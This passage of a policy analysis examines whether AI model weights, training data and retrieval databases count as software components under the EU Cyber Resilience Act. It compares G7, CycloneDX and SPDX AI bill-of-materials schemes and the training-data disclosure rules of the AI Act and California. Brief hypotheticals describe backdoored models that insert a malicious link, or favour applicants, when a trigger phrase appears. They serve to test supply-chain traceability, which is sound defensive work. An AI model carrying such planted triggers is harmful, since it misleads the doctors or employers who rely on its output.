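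File formats complicate both readings. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run when a program opens the file. An attacker can use these instructions to take over the computer, and a file that contains them clearly contains code. Files in the safetensors format hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. ONNX files store the weights together with the network's sequence of operations. It would be odd if a model's status as a component depended on the format in which its developer saved it.

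The literal reading is stronger for a file that contains only numbers. A manufacturer could therefore probably omit such a file from its SBOM without breaching Annex I, but it would risk an authority putting the Act's purpose above its wording. Listing the file takes almost no work, since the manufacturer already has the details an entry needs.

Whether weights count as components affects more than the SBOM. The Act also requires firms to vet third-party components and report their flaws to the maintainer. If weights are not components, neither duty clearly applies to a downloaded model. The firm must still assess the security risks of the whole product, and the Act defines a vulnerability as a flaw in the product that a cyber threat can exploit. Suppose someone has trained the model to insert a link to a malicious website whenever a note contains a certain phrase. The firm would have to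 deal with that flaw even if the weights were not components, but it would have had less of a specific duty to check the model's origins beforehand.

If the Commission ever specifies the elements of the SBOM, it could include a field for models, but that power would not let it change the definition of a component, which is in the Act itself.

### Training data and retrieval databases

The case for counting training data as a component is weaker than the case for weights. Annex I requires manufacturers to document the components "contained in" their products, and the several thousand sample summaries used to fine-tune the medical model are neither in the installer nor computer code. A model that writes software may have been trained on millions of source code files, which consist of computer code, but the product does not contain those files either.

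The Act treats training data more like a compiler, which affects the whole product without being a component of it, than like a software library. One could argue that a dataset should count as a component even after training has turned it into weights, because a compiled program's SBOM names the libraries that went into it although the program does not contain its source code. But a compiled library still performs its functions, and a binary analysis tool can often recognise it, whereas training spreads the effect of a dataset over weights that every other dataset has also changed. Models do memorise some passages word for word, so a little of the data may survive in recognisable form, but this is an accident of training and hardly an integration that anyone intended.

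A retrieval database is a collection of documents that a program searches while running to give the model relevant passages along with the user's request. Suppose the medical program comes with a database of official drug leaflets, which it uses to check the names of medicines. The database engine that stores and searches the leaflets is ordinary software and belongs in the SBOM. The leaflets themselves are text, so on the literal reading they don't belong in it. The index that helps the engine find similar passages is a table of numbers, and is no more computer code than the weights are.

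In practice, the leaflets are much more like a conventional component than the weights are. The firm can give the collection a version number, see exactly what is in it and replace a faulty leaflet without changing anything else. An attacker who altered a leaflet could change what the program tells the doctor. The integrity requirement in Annex I obliges the firm to guard against this, because it covers stored data as well as programs, but the SBOM provision does not require the firm to record which edition of the leaflets it shipped.

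Moving the database to the firm's own server would not change this. Under recital 11, a service that provides a database can be part of the product, but the Act covers the service itself, and the contents remain data.

### High-risk AI and data poisoning

Some AI products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. Article 15 of the AI Act requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their makers must guard against attacks including data poisoning (manipulation of the training data) and model poisoning (manipulation of a pretrained model used in training).

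Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if three conditions hold, which spares manufacturers from proving the same thing twice. The product must satisfy Part I of Annex I to the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's processes must satisfy Part II, and the EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The system must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately. The AI Act's procedure generally governs the assessment, but some important and critical products must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedures for cybersecurity.

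If a company makes a program that employers install on their own computers to rank job applicants, it needs an SBOM to use Article 12, because Part II of Annex I requires one. In that sense the SBOM becomes part of the evidence for compliance with the AI Act. But Annex I never mentions data poisoning, so a manufacturer might hope that ordinary software security would satisfy both laws.

The third condition makes that hard to argue, since the declaration has to meet the standard in Article 15 as well as the one in Annex I. Recital 51 supports the same conclusion, because the European Union expects manufacturers of high-risk systems to consider "data poisoning or adversarial attacks" in their risk assessments and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. The better reading is that Article 12 saves less work than its wording first suggests, because the company can use one assessment for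 both laws but must still examine how its model was trained.

The Commission has yet to explain in detail how this should work. Orrick reported in September 2026 that guidance on how the two laws fit together was still only a possibility, as it had been in the March draft. When the Commission announced the July text in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, it promised only to consider further guidance as needed. The July text appeared in the Official Journal on 17 November 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Orientaciones sobre la aplicación del Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia*, 2026). An answer could come sooner through the Commission's FAQs, which it revises as questions arise and which reached version 1.4 on 4 September (ORC Working Group, *CRA FAQ*).

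For the recruitment program, the SBOM would help little with the poisoning part of the assessment. Suppose an attacker slipped a few hundred invented applications into a public dataset, so that the finished model favours anyone who uses a particular phrase. The SBOM could still name the model correctly and give a hash that matches the file, because the poisoning happened before anyone computed the hash. The company would need to know which dataset its supplier used, but the Act's definition of an SBOM does not require that information.

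If the medical program left out drug doses, that would not count as a security problem, because there is no attacker and nothing to exploit. The firm could comply fully with the Cyber Resilience Act without tracing the omission to its source.

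## What a bill of materials for AI would list

The Cyber Resilience Act does not make clear whether an SBOM must list a model, and it almost certainly does not require an SBOM to list training data. Several groups have drafted lists that would cover both. The most official comes from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which published *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) for Artificial Intelligence – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries issued it in collaboration with the European Commission. Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN led the work, which expanded an outline from June 2025, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*.

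### Fifty elements in seven clusters

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole product, including its parts, data flows and intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the product |
| Datasets | 10 | Data used at any stage of a model's life, including testing |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware the product runs on |
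| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and where to look up known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The clusters add up to 50 elements. OpenRegTech's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026), an independent machine-readable version, also has 50. Friedman and Leiserson give a total of 48 but don't explain how they counted.

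The working group describes the elements as guidelines that are "not mandatory" and create no standards or legal duties, although some countries may require the same information under other laws. The elements supplement the ordinary SBOM. Nine of the ten metadata elements match the nine fields that CISA uses to describe an SBOM. The tenth records dependencies, and an author can use it to state that one component is "largely derived from" another, which could describe a fine-tuned model as well as a modified library.

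The system-level cluster covers some things that the Cyber Resilience Act does not. An author can record the outside services that a product calls under "system data flow". The maker of an app that sends text to another company's model could therefore declare that service, but could not supply a hash for the model because it has never held the file.

The working group also considered an element for autonomy, meaning how far a system can make decisions without a person. It accepted that this would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, particularly an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. It left the element out, apparently because countries may handle autonomy differently, for example through safety rules. That is a weak reason, because the list is voluntary and binds no country. The group included uptime and response time, which are much less useful than autonomy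 to someone whose AI agent has been hijacked.

### The model and dataset entries

| | Model | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer | Name, identifier |
| Integrity | Hash value, hash algorithm | Hash |
| Terms of use | Licence | Licence |
| Origin | Description (which includes lineage), training properties | Provenance, dependency relationship |
| Characteristics | Properties, input-output properties | Description, content, statistical properties, sensitivity |
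| Further reading | External references | None |

Seven of the thirteen model elements are CISA's component fields applied to a model, and they keep some of CISA's wording. The working group defines a model's hash as the fingerprint of an "executable component artifact" and gives the weights as an example, although a file that contains only numbers is not executable. CISA allows only one producer for each component, but the G7 list has room for every company that pretrained or fine-tuned the model, which suits AI better.

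The working group wants authors to record a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models it was developed from, expressly including models used for distillation, such as the larger model in the medical example. But it puts lineage in the "model description", together with the model's abilities, limitations and software dependencies. A firm with forty products can search identifier fields for a model's name more easily and reliably than free text, because authors writing free text may abbreviate the name or mention the model only as a comparison.

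For datasets, "provenance" covers who supplied the data and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. If the data is synthetic, the entry should also give the method that produced it. "Sensitivity" covers personal, copyrighted, medical and national security data. There is no element for a dataset's version, although datasets often change. If someone poisoned the March version of a public dataset, developers would need to know which version they had used.

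None of the 50 elements clearly connects a model to its datasets. The nearest is the "dataset dependency relationship", which the working group describes as the software used to make the dataset and any earlier dataset it came from. OpenRegTech instead defines this element as a link between a model and its training or test data. The difference hardly matters for a product with one model, but a bill of materials for a product with six models and twenty datasets could fully comply with the G7's text without showing which data went into which model.

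### How the file formats represent models

The working group left the technical details to others, and the two main SBOM formats already have places for models and datasets. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which defines version 1.7 of CycloneDX, includes machine learning models in its scope. In this format a model is one type of component and a dataset is another. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* demonstrates the layout with a fictional text-to-speech model. An abbreviated entry for the medical model would look like this:

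```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "notes-summariser",
  "version": "1.0",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [
      { "type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "general-model" }
    ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [ { "ref": "sample-summaries" } ]
    }
  }
}
```

The "ancestors" field names the model that the developer started from. The "datasets" field points to a separate entry for the training data, which provides the link missing from the G7 list. The model card can also hold test results, limitations and ethical concerns. But a valid entry may not identify the data precisely. In CycloneDX's own example, the training dataset is listed with a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT" but no hash, so a reader could not tell whether the data at that address had changed since training.

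SPDX 3 spreads the same information over separate records. The SPDX project's AI profile, a set of fields for describing models, covers a model's type, field of use, energy consumption and limitations, among other things. It also has a field for autonomy. A second profile covers datasets, including their versions, sources and licences. The connections between models and datasets are records too:

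```
general-model       ancestorOf   notes-summariser
notes-summariser    trainedOn    sample-summaries
```

*What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) calls the result a "knowledge graph" and counts 76 relationship types in the test release of version 3.1, up from 59. This design helps when information arrives late. If a researcher discovers a model's true ancestor a year after the model's release, they can publish the connection as a new record. In CycloneDX the connection is part of the model's own entry, so whoever maintains that entry would normally have to revise it. But a CycloneDX entry is easier to read by itself because most of what the author knows about the model is in one place.

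Neither design settles where to list the larger model that wrote the sample summaries. An author could list it as an ancestor, which fits the G7's view of lineage. Another could reasonably name it in the dataset entry as the source of the text, because the medical model contains none of its weights. A program that checks only one of these places will miss the larger model in lists that use the other. Both formats are still changing, so their maintainers could still agree on one place. SPDX warned that some features of version 3.1 might not reach the final release, and CycloneDX planned version 2.0 for autumn 2026.

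### A list for the medical program

Suppose the developer who posted the medical model names the general model on the download page but describes the fine-tuning data only as "machine-written summaries". The firm selling the program could then use the G7's elements to fill in a short AI bill of materials, as follows.

| Element | What the entry would contain | Can the firm fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
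| System components | The firm's code, its libraries and one model | Yes |
| System data flow | Notes stay on the doctor's computer | Yes |
| Model name, version and producer | The details on the download page | Yes, though there may be no version number |
| Model hash | A SHA-256 fingerprint of the weights file | Yes, by computing it |
| Model licence | The terms on the download page | Yes, but it should ask whether the general model's terms also apply |
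| Lineage: general model | Its name and exact version | Name only, so it must ask for the version |
| Lineage: larger model | Its name, and when the developer used it | Must ask |
| Fine-tuning data: identifier and hash | A label and fingerprint for the sample summaries | Must ask, since only the developer has the file |
| Fine-tuning data: provenance | Where the sample notes came from and how the developer had them summarised | Must ask |
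| Fine-tuning data: sensitivity | Whether any notes came from real patients | Must ask |
| General model's pretraining data | Sources, filtering and hashes | Probably stays unknown |
| Larger model's training data | The same | Probably stays unknown |

The firm can describe the file it holds, but it depends on other people for almost everything about how the file was made. The developer may well answer its questions, because they concern a few thousand summaries that one person or team produced. Even a helpful developer might not know exactly which model wrote the summaries, since companies that offer models over the internet can update a model without changing its name. In that case the most useful entry would be the model's name and a range of dates.

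A hospital might refuse to buy the program if it learned that the sample notes included identifiable patient records.

The last two rows are harder because the companies that trained the general model and the larger model have little reason to answer a small firm's letter, and the company that trained the larger model has no business relationship with the firm. The firm may still learn something from the training data summaries that some laws require, or from studies that trace a model's lineage, but these are unlikely to have enough detail to search for a particular dataset.

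### A shorter list

Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7's elements amount to a minimum. They compare the list with the 2021 elements from the US government's work on SBOMs, which Friedman had led, and argue that a voluntary list can hardly serve as a floor. This argument is weak because CISA's minimum elements for ordinary software create no new requirements either, and a buyer can write either list into a contract.

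Friedman and Leiserson's objection to the content is more convincing. They consider many of the G7's details too open-ended for different organisations to fill in consistently. "Security controls", for instance, can include encryption, physical barriers and filters on user input, so two companies could answer truthfully and at length without giving a buyer anything to compare. Their other example, "model input-output properties", is less persuasive, since the G7's suggestions for it include the length of text a model can handle and whether it accepts images, both of which are easy to standardise. They also complain that the G7 list did not come from an open process involving software companies and security researchers, as the 2021 elements did.

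As a starting point for such a process, they propose a shorter list, to go with a full SBOM for the product's code.

| | Feasible now | Useful but harder |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Name, version or date, location, integrity reference, sensitivity, licence, supplier, creator, supporting documents | Original sources, lineage, country of origin, processing history |
| Model | Name, version, identifiers, integrity reference, licence, supplier, original producer, lineage, supporting documents | Role in the product |

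Friedman and Leiserson list eighteen fields for immediate use and five that need more work. The integrity reference can be a hash or an equivalent, which leaves some flexibility for datasets too large or scattered to fingerprint as a single file. Listing suppliers separately from creators helps because many developers download data from someone who did not make it. Model lineage has its own field, a clear improvement on the G7's free-text description, though Friedman and Leiserson concede that it will be hard to fill in precisely after heavy retraining or a merger of several models.

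The shorter list is easier to complete partly because it postpones some difficult and important information. With only the eighteen fields, the list for the medical program would include the sample summaries and their creator, but it would name the larger model only if the author counted it as an ancestor. An author who regarded the model as a source of data would put it under "original sources", which is in the harder column and so is left for later.

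Friedman and Leiserson expect that origin, lineage and country of origin will often be missing for the most widely used commercial models, because the companies treat them as trade secrets. They would still keep these fields in a future minimum standard and require whoever writes a bill of materials to record each gap as a "known unknown". They hope that visible gaps and pressure from customers will make disclosure more normal.

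This rule would help the medical firm's customers, who could see that nobody had told the firm about the pretraining data. But "known unknown" does not separate missing information from withheld information, and CISA dropped the phrase from its 2026 elements after organisations complained that it was ambiguous. CISA's version does separate the two, but it still falls short for a long AI supply chain. The firm would correctly mark the pretraining data as unknown, even though the company that trained the general model knows what it used and has chosen not to publish it. Customers would learn more if there were a third label for information that a supplier refused to give.

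### What automatically generated lists contain

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) measures how much of this information developers already publish on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The researchers collected records for 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3 per cent. Most of these generate text. They ran a free tool from the OWASP GenAI Security Project on each one. The tool gathers what the publisher has posted about a model and turns it into a CycloneDX file.

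The tool also gives each file a score out of 100. It checks for certain fields in five categories and multiplies the share present in each category by that category's weight.

| Category | Weight | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic details of the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
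| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The points add up to about 57. The tool then deducts 10 or 20 per cent if critical fields are missing, and another 5 per cent if at least five important fields are missing. The average final score was 54.31, roughly what a 5 per cent deduction would leave. Scores ranged only from 46.6 to 68.7.

The score for required fields was 100 per cent because the tool can fill them in whatever the publisher has disclosed. The four fields are the name and version of the file format and the file's own serial number and version number, none of which describes the model. The researchers also excluded any file that did not parse correctly, so the perfect score shows that the tool produces valid files. The metadata score barely varied either, so practically every model received the same 28 points from these two categories before deductions.

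The individual fields are more informative than the total. The files listed a licence for 73 per cent of models, technical limitations for 17 per cent and a safety assessment for 10 per cent. They listed at least one dataset for 38,542 models, or 39 per cent. Of the publishers who linked to a research paper, 65 per cent named a dataset, compared with 35 per cent of those who did not. Nearly every file had a model description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text, and the tool awarded points for the placeholders too.

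Some of the gaps probably come from the tool. It recorded no intended use for any of the 97,940 models, although publishers often include a section on intended use in their model cards, the pages that describe models on the site. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. The 19.51 per cent for model cards is therefore best understood as the share of information that reached the machine-readable file, and developers have probably disclosed more than that in ordinary prose.

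The dataset figure, by contrast, may overstate disclosure. A publisher who names one small fine-tuning dataset counts as having filled in the field, even if nobody has disclosed the trillions of words used to train the original model. Although 39 per cent of models list at least one dataset, the share with a complete list is likely to be much lower.

An automatically generated list can still be useful, because it identifies a model, links to its files and makes its publisher's declarations searchable. If someone discovered that a public dataset was poisoned, a search of the 97,940 files would quickly find the models whose publishers had named it, but would miss those whose publishers had used it without saying so. For the medical model, the tool could not name the larger model, because the developer never mentioned it on the download page. Other tools, such as AIBoMGen, write and sign the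 list during training, so they can record a dataset that the publisher would otherwise leave out. But a developer would have to run such a tool from the start, and if the model began as someone else's weights, the tool would record only the later training.

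## Training data disclosure under AI laws

No law requires an AI bill of materials, but the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require developers to publish a description of their training data. The AI Act also requires fuller documentation that the public does not see. The idea of documenting training data this way came from researchers. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a "datasheet" for every dataset, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic parts, and a year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards.

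### The public summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including developers who give their models away, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The summary must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission published the template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began on 2 August. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began.

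The summary covers every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. It does not have to cover documents that a model only consults while running, such as the medical program's drug leaflets. The opening part identifies the developer and the model, gives the date of the latest data and describes the data's languages. The developer also ticks one of three ranges for the amount of each kind of content. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens (words or word fragments), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of ten thousand. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges instead of the precise figures for dataset size and composition that Open Future had proposed.

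The main part of the template deals with the sources of the data.

| Source | What the developer must name | What it can describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Each "large" one, with a link | The rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Nothing | The kind of content, such as text or images |
| Other private datasets | The main ones that are already publicly known | The rest |
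| Web pages the developer crawled | Its crawlers and the top 10 per cent of domain names | The types of site and the crawlers' behaviour |
| User data | Nothing | The services that supplied it |
| Synthetic data | Any general-purpose model on the market that generated it | Other models that generated it |
| Anything else | Nothing | All of it |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public datasets of its kind used in training, so at most 33 datasets can qualify for any one kind of content. A company that trains a model on 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets need not name any dataset of 150 billion tokens (more than a million books) or less. This threshold is reasonable for a summary of where most of the data came from, but it is poor for security because an attacker may need to tamper with only a small dataset to poison a model.

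The domain names are the most useful entry for a publisher who wants to know whether a company has scraped its articles. The developer ranks sites by how much of their content it scraped and lists the top 10 per cent. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the template is unclear about whether to rank sites separately for each type of content, such as text or images, and how to measure the size of that content. Whichever method developers use, a small newspaper could easily be left off the list. The European Commission recommends that developers answer if such a newspaper asks whether they scraped its site, but they can refuse.

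If a developer trains its model further on new data, it must update its training data summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A company that modifies someone else's model describes only the data it added, names the original model and links to that model's summary. A reader can follow these links from one model to the next, much as they can follow an SBOM's dependency entries from one component to another.

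Few fine-tuned models will have a training data summary. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The developer who fine-tuned the medical model on a few thousand summaries used far less. The companies that trained the general model and the larger model must each describe their own training data, but nobody has to disclose that the larger model wrote the sample summaries.

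### Documentation that the public does not see

Article 53 also requires two confidential documents. Annex XI lists what a developer must record in one of them, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The developer must describe the type and origin of the training and testing data, the number of data points, how it selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and bias. The annex also covers the model's design, number of parameters, and the computing power and energy used in training.

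Annex XII sets out what the developer must give to companies that build the model into their own products. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires this information to give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them comply with the AI Act. On training data, Annex XII requires only the type, origin and curation methods. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both annexes, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. So if the general model in the medical program came with a suitable open licence, the firm that sells the program would have to rely on the public summary.

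Many developers use a form from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to meet the requirements of both annexes. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary but the template for the public summary is compulsory. The form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, so a developer can fill it in once and send each recipient the right parts. Signatories keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, which would help an authority investigating a fault in an old model.

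The Annex XI file is in some ways more like an SBOM than the public summary, because it is confidential and an authority can demand it. But a developer can describe the type and origin of its data without identifying each dataset by name, version and hash. An authority that learned of a poisoned dataset could not count on finding it listed in the file.

Annex IV goes further for high-risk AI systems. The seller must document the system's training datasets, where relevant in datasheets, including where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned. The seller must also record any pretrained systems or tools from other companies and explain how it used or changed them. Annex IV therefore covers both the data and the earlier models, as an AI bill of materials would. But a company that uses another company's model in a program for ranking job applicants can document only what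 that supplier is willing to reveal, and the supplier has to disclose only what Annex XII requires.

No company has to have an Annex IV file yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The recruitment program would thus come under Annex IV nine days before the Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM requirement takes effect.

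### California and elsewhere

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it covers generative AI systems made available since January 2022. Developers of these systems must post a summary of the training datasets on their websites. A federal court order quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) calls this a "high-level summary" covering at least twelve topics. The topics listed in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* by CAIDP, a group that supports the law, include the datasets' sources or owners, purpose and size, copyright, personal information, dates of collection and first use, and synthetic data.

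California's statute has no template and no size thresholds for naming datasets, so developers decide how much detail to give on each topic. But it reaches further down the supply chain than the AI Act because it also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, which can include fine-tuning. The developer who posted the medical model would probably have to describe the sample summaries and declare that they were synthetic. However, the topic on synthetic data does not require developers to name the model that generated it, so customers might still not learn about the larger model.

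xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argues that the law is too vague, compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. That ruling concerned xAI's chances of success and did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed the same month, and the CAIDP expected the appeals court to decide before the end of 2026.

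Other countries require companies to explain their training data but not to publish a summary of it. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, let regulators require a provider to explain the source, scale, type and labelling rules of its training data. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires operators of high-impact AI to be able to give an overview of the training data as far as technically feasible.

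### Comparison with the SBOM

| | SBOM (Cyber Resilience Act) | Public summary (AI Act) | Annexes XI and XII (AI Act) | Annex IV (AI Act) | AB 2013 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Manufacturer of a product with digital elements | Developer of a general-purpose model | The same, unless exempt as open source | Provider of a high-risk system | Developer of a public generative AI system |
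| Unit listed | Software component | Large dataset, domain name or category of data | Type and origin of data | Dataset, third-party model or tool | Datasets, in summary |
| Who sees it | Authorities on request | Everyone | Authorities on request (XI), companies using the model (XII) | Authorities on request, and notified bodies where involved | Everyone |
| Format | Machine-readable | Template of short answers and tick boxes | None fixed, though the code has a form | None fixed | None fixed |
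| Main purpose | Finding and fixing flaws | Helping people enforce their rights | Supervision and integration | Evidence of compliance | Informing the public |
| After a change | Update the technical documentation | Update within six months, or sooner if significant | Keep up to date | Keep up to date | Publish again for each substantial modification |

The AI Act's public summary of training data is less detailed than the SBOM, which is confidential and helps people fix flaws. The summary mainly helps rights holders. The European Commission gives five reasons for publishing it: to help people enforce copyright, to support data protection and consumer rights, to let companies that use a model check the diversity of its data, to support research, and to make markets more competitive. None of these is about tracing a known flaw, although researchers could use the summary to study risks that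 come from the data.

A list of domain names would tell a newspaper whether a developer had scraped its website, with no need for a hash or version number. The summary would be less useful to a security team trying to find the models trained on a poisoned dataset. It would name the dataset if it was large, but the template does not expressly require the dataset's version, and the team would have to read every developer's summary.

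The SBOM and the public summary list different things, so they would still differ if both were published or both were kept confidential. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt et al., 2026) compares data disclosure to nutrition labels and argues that policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. This criticism applies only partly to the public summary, because rights holders are a clear group of users for it. The domain list would serve them well if developers filled it in.

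### Two summaries from leading developers

Neither OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) nor Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists any crawled domains.

| Entry | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the summary | 2 September 2026 | 2 July 2026 |
| Model's release in the EU | 3 September 2026 | November 2025 |
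| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, for text | No names, only sectors such as education and law |
| Domain names crawled | Categories, such as patent repositories and government resources | Categories, such as educational and legal websites |
| Period of crawling | March 2013 to May 2026 | A knowledge cut-off of January 2025 |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, with others unnamed | The Gemini 3 family, with others unnamed |

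OpenAI selected the top range for every kind of content, which means over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images and over a million hours each of audio and video. The only dataset it named was Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. It also reported using public image, audio and video datasets but named none of them. Under the 3 per cent rule, it could leave out every image dataset only if it used at least 34 and none was large. That is possible, but OpenAI did not give this as the reason.

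Other entries are hard to interpret. The crawling period starts in March 2013, but OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so either someone else collected the earliest pages or the dates refer to the age of the pages. When asked whether it had licensing agreements with rights holders, the company added an "Other" box to the template's "Yes" and "No" and wrote about broad partnerships. It ticked "No" for training on users' interactions with the model and "Yes" for training on interactions with its other products, and it named ChatGPT as one of them. These answers are consistent if "the model" means only GPT-6 Astra, which had no public users during its training. But someone who read only the first answer could conclude that OpenAI had not trained on chats at all.

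The entry on synthetic data is the most informative because it lists three earlier models whose outputs were used to train the new one. OpenAI also used "specialized internal and third-party models" but did not name them. If any of the third-party models were general-purpose models on the EU market, the template required OpenAI to name those.

Google published even less about its sources. It named no public dataset, and it gave only a knowledge cutoff date where the template calls for the start and end of the crawling period. It also listed the Gemini 3 family as a source of its own synthetic training data. Earlier members may have produced data for later ones, but readers cannot tell which models trained on that data. The summary names seven models, including an image generator and a model for live conversation, but introduces them with "such as", so the list may be incomplete. The European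 Commission allows one summary for several models only if their separate summaries would be identical, and it requires the developer to specify which models the summary covers. By contrast, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) identified the four models covered by its Apertus 1.5 summary and linked to them.

Google dated the first version of its summary for Gemini 3 Pro more than seven months after the model's release, although the template requires publication by the day of release. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra the day before release.

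Developers have been just as cautious in California. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic contained broad descriptions but did not detail particular datasets.

### Independent assessments

The leading developers published no summaries for months after the duty began. In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that the documentation OpenAI, Google and Mistral released with their new models described training data only briefly, in far less detail than the template requires.

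For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for training content summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template. The researchers scored each against 242 questions, giving 1 for a sufficient answer, 0.5 for a partial answer and 0 for an insufficient answer, and weighted the answers by importance. They calculated separate scores for transparency (how clear and complete the information was) and usefulness (whether people could find and understand it well enough to act on it).

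Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, came first with 92.9 per cent for transparency and 97.1 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with 33.3 and 24.5 per cent. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft had meant the document to meet the AI Act's requirement.

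The scores measure how well a developer completed the template, and a high score does not always mean that a reader learns much. The image company Bria AI scored 94.7 per cent for usefulness, but it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. An outsider could not tell from the entry on that data which collections Bria AI had used. One researcher scored each document and a second checked the work, so small differences between high scores deserve little weight, but the gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too large for the scoring method to explain.

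Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has continued the assessment. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, gave the summaries an average grade of about C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No developer had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl but not which of its dated releases they had used, so nobody could look up the pages. The lab also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI, for example, had put its own on a general help page about the AI Act.

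By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had counted 80 summaries, of which the lab had graded 64. All the summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral received a C or C+ for transparency. The A grades went to smaller or publicly backed developers such as Pleias, OpenLLM France and the Swiss team. Some of these developers also publish their training data, so they give up little by writing a detailed summary. Their results show that a developer can complete the template properly, but a company with more to hide from competitors may have more to lose by doing so.

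The AI Accountability Lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but did not seem to have one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sora 2. The true number may be lower. For instance, the list includes a "Gemini Flash 3.1 Lite", but Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family explicitly covers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The lab objects to summaries that cover a whole model family because developers may train the models in it differently.

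### Enforcement since August 2026

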